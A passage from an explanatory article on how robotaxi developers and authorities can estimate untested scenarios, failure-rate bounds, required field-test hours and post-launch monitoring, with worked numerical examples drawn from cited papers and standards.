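Here t is the number of events and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 10,000 events and a 5 per cent chance of error, the margin is about 5 percentage points, ten times the estimate. The fleet would have to record about 25 million unusual events to shrink the margin to 0.1 points. A developer who checks the bound repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin. For 100 checks, the paper's correction widens it by about 43 per cent.

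The paper tested its methods on a fixed collection of 4,961 coding sessions, so it could identify exactly which kinds of failure a sample had missed. A robotaxi developer can't do this because it never has a complete collection of scenarios to compare its sample with.

One sighting isn't enough either, because a developer who has recorded a single fallen cyclist can hardly claim to have tested for them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing method to estimate the total probability of all conditions with fewer examples than a chosen threshold. If unseen types make up 0.5 per cent of events, and types with one to 29 examples make up another 8 per cent, the blind-spot mass for a threshold of 30 is 8.5 per cent. This is more useful to an authority than the unseen share alone because it also shows where the developer's evidence is thin.

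All these estimates depend on how analysts sort the events. Filing a cyclist towing a trailer as a new type, rather than under "cyclist", raises the estimate of what is still missing. Two honest teams could therefore get very different results from the same recordings, so an authority should see the sorting rules along with the estimate. The estimates also don't measure severity, since a new type of event counts the same whether it is harmless or involves a person under the car.

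### The long tail

Rare dangers are hardest to find when there are many types. Suppose that in each of two cities, a taxi meets a dangerous event once every 10,000 hours on average. The first city has ten types of danger, each occurring once every 100,000 hours, and the second has 1,000 types, each occurring once every 10 million hours.

After a trial of a million hours, the developer in the first city has almost certainly met all ten types of dangerous event and can correct the taxi's response to each. The developer in the second city has also met about 100 dangerous events, but they belong to roughly 95 types, which leaves about 905 unknown. Even if engineers perfectly correct the taxi's response to every type they have seen, they remove less than a tenth of the danger. A fleet of 3,000 taxis that each drive 10 hours a day would then meet an unknown type nearly three times a day.

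Good–Turing estimation can distinguish between these cities. In the first, almost no type of event has occurred only once, so the estimated unseen share is close to zero. In the second, about 90 of the 100 events are the only one of their type, so the estimate is about 90 per cent. But these estimates rely on a million hours of driving. In a 10,000-hour trial, either developer would expect to see only one dangerous event and would have almost no data for the calculation.

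Scenario sets can omit ordinary events as well as rare ones. Many of the simulated collisions that Waymo's scenarios had missed involved a vehicle leaving a parking space or driveway.

### What 1,000 passes show

Suppose a taxi passes all 1,000 of its tests. If it failed in 0.3 per cent of such situations, it would pass all 1,000 only about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. When there are no failures, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

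An upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate is not very reassuring for a common situation, because if each of 3,000 taxis meets that situation once a day, the fleet could still fail nine times a day. Three million passes would lower the bound to one in a million, and a developer could run that many tests in simulation. At that scale, though, the simulator's errors matter more than the number of runs. If the simulator wrongly reports a pass in one of every 1,000 cases, the real failure rate could be about 1 in 1,000 however many tests the developer adds.

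The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that testers drew them at random from the situations the taxi will encounter. Many of the tests described so far don't meet these conditions.

Repeating a test in a simulator that always gives the same result adds no information, and near-duplicates add very little. If 1,000 tests consist of 20 situations with 50 trivial variations each, the developer has about 20 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.3 to about 14 per cent. This is a realistic concern because automated tools can produce dozens of crashes from only a few situations.

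Adaptive search breaks the second condition, because the program is designed to pick dangerous scenarios. A search that finds no failures implies that the taxi is even safer on the road only if the program searched the right scenarios and the taxi also copes with easier ones.

Scenario coverage also supports a claim of safety only if a pass shows that the taxi drove acceptably. Myers and Saigol point out that a single run without a fail doesn't necessarily show this. The taxi may have missed a pedestrian by a hand's width. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors rate how well people drive, so that engineers can turn "competent" driving into measurable limits. So far its proof of concept covers only the distance to the car ahead on highways, and a robotaxi needs such limits for hundreds of situations.

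### Thirty million hours without a death

A developer could avoid the problem of choosing scenarios by driving on real roads until the record speaks for itself. Betschinske and colleagues take the necessary amount of driving from ISO 21448:

hours without an event = −ln(α) ÷ acceptable rate

Here α is the accepted chance that an unsafe system passes. For α = 5 per cent and the EU's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the result is about 30 million hours. A hundred test cars each driving 10 hours a day would need 82 years. Baidu had reported 240 million driverless kilometres by mid-2026, which is still only about 10 million hours at an average of 25 km/h.

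If someone dies within the 30 million hours, the taxi fails the test. The developer can't then extend the test, because that would give an unsafe taxi a second chance to pass. The developer could plan from the start to allow one death, but the test would then take about 47 million hours. Even a taxi with half the permitted death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 30 million hours without a death.

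*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this problem the "approval trap" in its review of earlier work. A developer would have to put the taxi into service to collect the evidence needed for permission to do so.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to shorten field tests. One is to count an event that can lead to harm and happens more often than the harm itself. Suppose a taxi's hard braking without reason is allowed to cause at most 10 deaths per billion hours. A vehicle is close behind in 1 of 10 such stops, its driver fails to avoid a crash in 1 of 10 of those cases, and 1 crash in 1,000 is fatal. On these assumptions, one stop in 100,000 kills someone, so the taxi may brake this way at most once every 1,000 hours. The developer can demonstrate that rate with 3,000 hours of driving.

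This method requires far fewer test hours, but the result depends on the three assumed probabilities. If 1 crash in 100 is fatal instead of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs ten times as many hours. The probabilities can also change with the taxi's design. A taxi that brakes harder gives the driver behind less time to react, so figures from an older model may be too optimistic for a new one.

Redundancy can also reduce the testing needed, provided the sensors fail independently. If the camera and lidar can each detect a pedestrian alone, the developer can test each to a lower standard and multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both fail. Common-cause failures make this estimate too low. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 encounters and just 5 per cent of those failures also disable the other sensor, both fail about 50 times as often as estimated.

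The researchers based their calculation on automatic emergency braking, which is much simpler than a robotaxi, and they describe their ratings as subjective. They found that all ten approaches had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace field tests. They rated simulated field tests as not yet ready for use.

Field tests also have a correlation problem. The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. A citywide power cut violates both assumptions, because it affects hundreds of taxis in the same hour and none on most other days. A fleet could drive 30 million hours without a power cut, earthquake or flood, and its record would contain no evidence about any of them.

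### Tuning to known tests

Good results can mislead once engineers know the tests. Suppose a taxi fails 20 of 1,000 known scenarios, and the engineers change its software until it passes all of them. The test result is the same whether they repaired the general cause of each failure or only adjusted a threshold until those 20 cases passed. The first kind of fix makes the taxi safer, but with the second it may fail almost as often as before in similar situations.

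An authority can check whether the engineers' improvements work beyond the known scenarios by keeping some scenarios hidden from them. If the improved taxi fails 6 of 300 hidden scenarios, its failure rate is 2 per cent, the same as its original rate on the known ones, and the improvements probably work only on those. If it passes all 300, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of scenarios from the same source.

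Hidden tests become less useful with repeated use, however, because each attempt teaches the developer something about what the authority looks for, even if the developer learns only whether the taxi passed. The authority therefore has to replace the hidden cases regularly or generate them at random from wide ranges. This makes passes in the third step far more credible but does little for the first step, because a hidden test drawn from an incomplete list has the same gaps as the list.

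### After an update or in a new city

Test results apply to the software version that produced them. Suppose a developer with 3,000 taxis releases an update every four weeks. Each version drives about 840,000 hours before the next one replaces it, less than a thirtieth of the 30 million hours in the earlier calculation. To reach that total, the developer must count hours from older versions and argue that the changes since then have not made the taxi less safe.

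This argument is easy to make for a corrected map label but hard to make for a retrained neural network, which may respond differently in situations that nobody meant to change. Developers can and should rerun all the simulations for every version, but track and road tests are too slow to repeat each time. Consumer Reports emphasises that safety claims have to remain valid as software changes and operating areas grow.

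*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), from TU Braunschweig, proposes developing the safety argument alongside the taxi from the start. The developer sets a baseline, extends the argument as the design changes, and maintains it while the taxi is in service. The paper demonstrates this on a car's response to leaving its ODD. If every claim is linked to its requirement and tests, engineers can see which evidence an update affects. A new fog detector, for instance, would require new tests of how the taxi leaves its ODD, but perhaps not of its door locks. The links don't help with unexpected side effects, so some random retesting is still necessary.

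A new city can invalidate the calculation even if the software stays the same. When Waymo expanded from the suburbs of Phoenix, its cars met 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians in the new areas. If people step out from behind vans nine times as often, that row of the risk table rises from 10 to 90 deaths per billion hours. The total rises from 30 to 110, which is above the EU's indicative limit, even though the taxi handles each encounter as well as before. The developer can fix this part of the problem fairly easily by recording traffic in the new city with human drivers, updating the frequencies and repeating the calculation before the service opens. Trams, local gestures and unusual junctions need new scenarios as well as new frequencies.

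### Severity envelopes and combined evidence

Supporters of scenario testing have several replies to these objections, including the severity envelope from DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), which would let a few extreme tests represent thousands of milder ones.

That works only for software that behaves consistently, which most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested did not. They conclude that the state of the art can't provide strong enough guarantees for essential properties of autopilots, and they recommend designing autopilots for consistency from the start. Until a developer can show that its software is consistent, it should add random cases from inside the envelope. If 300 such cases all pass, it can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent for that family. An envelope with random checks is therefore a good way to repair the second step within each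 family, but it can't reveal a missing family.

Another reply is that nobody relies on scenarios alone. Under Regulation 185, assessors should consider simulation, track and road tests together, and different methods catch different errors. If each of three methods independently missed 10 per cent of the defects, all three would miss only 1 in 1,000. Real methods are less independent, because engineers often take the track tests from the simulation list, so a scenario missing from the list is missing from both. Unstaged road trials and a hazard analysis by a separate team add more than these track tests do, because they can reveal scenarios that the list's creators never considered. Track tests are most valuable for the fourth step, since they can show whether the simulator predicts what the real car does.

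### Opening small and checking predictions

A developer can also accept that some uncertainty will remain and open the service gradually, which limits the harm if the safety case is wrong. Suppose a taxi's true death rate is ten times the EU's indicative limit, but nobody knows this. A hundred taxis that each drive 10 hours a day would cause 0.18 deaths on average in six months, while three thousand would cause more than five.

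Starting with a small fleet does little to reveal a mistaken claim of safety. Six months without a death in that fleet show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below one death every 60,000 hours. The limit is one death every 10 million hours, which is more than 100 times lower. A developer therefore needs grounds for expansion other than the absence of deaths so far.

Monitoring a robotaxi service can test a safety case much faster if it tracks common events rather than deaths. Suppose the developer predicted one failed attempt to stop safely every 10,000 hours. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each running ten hours a day, should then have about three a day. If the prediction is correct, the chance of nine or more in a single day is about 0.4 per cent, so one such day is a good reason to investigate. ISO 21448 already requires developers to monitor the service after release, which can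 include checking their estimate of the remaining risk. Under the EU regulation, a developer who departs from the standard scenario parameters has to support its own assumptions with data from the running service.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, says the true test of these systems will come from operational experience. That is reasonable for frequent events, provided that before launch the developer writes down its predictions and decides which results would make it restrict the service. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe CERTAIN, a European project running until 2028 that aims to give early warning when a system's responses differ from those expected.

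This method takes a long time to reveal rare fatal scenarios. If a situation kills someone once every 10 million hours, the first death in a fleet of 3,000 taxis will occur after about 11 months on average. With an update every four weeks, the developer will have replaced the software about a dozen times by then.
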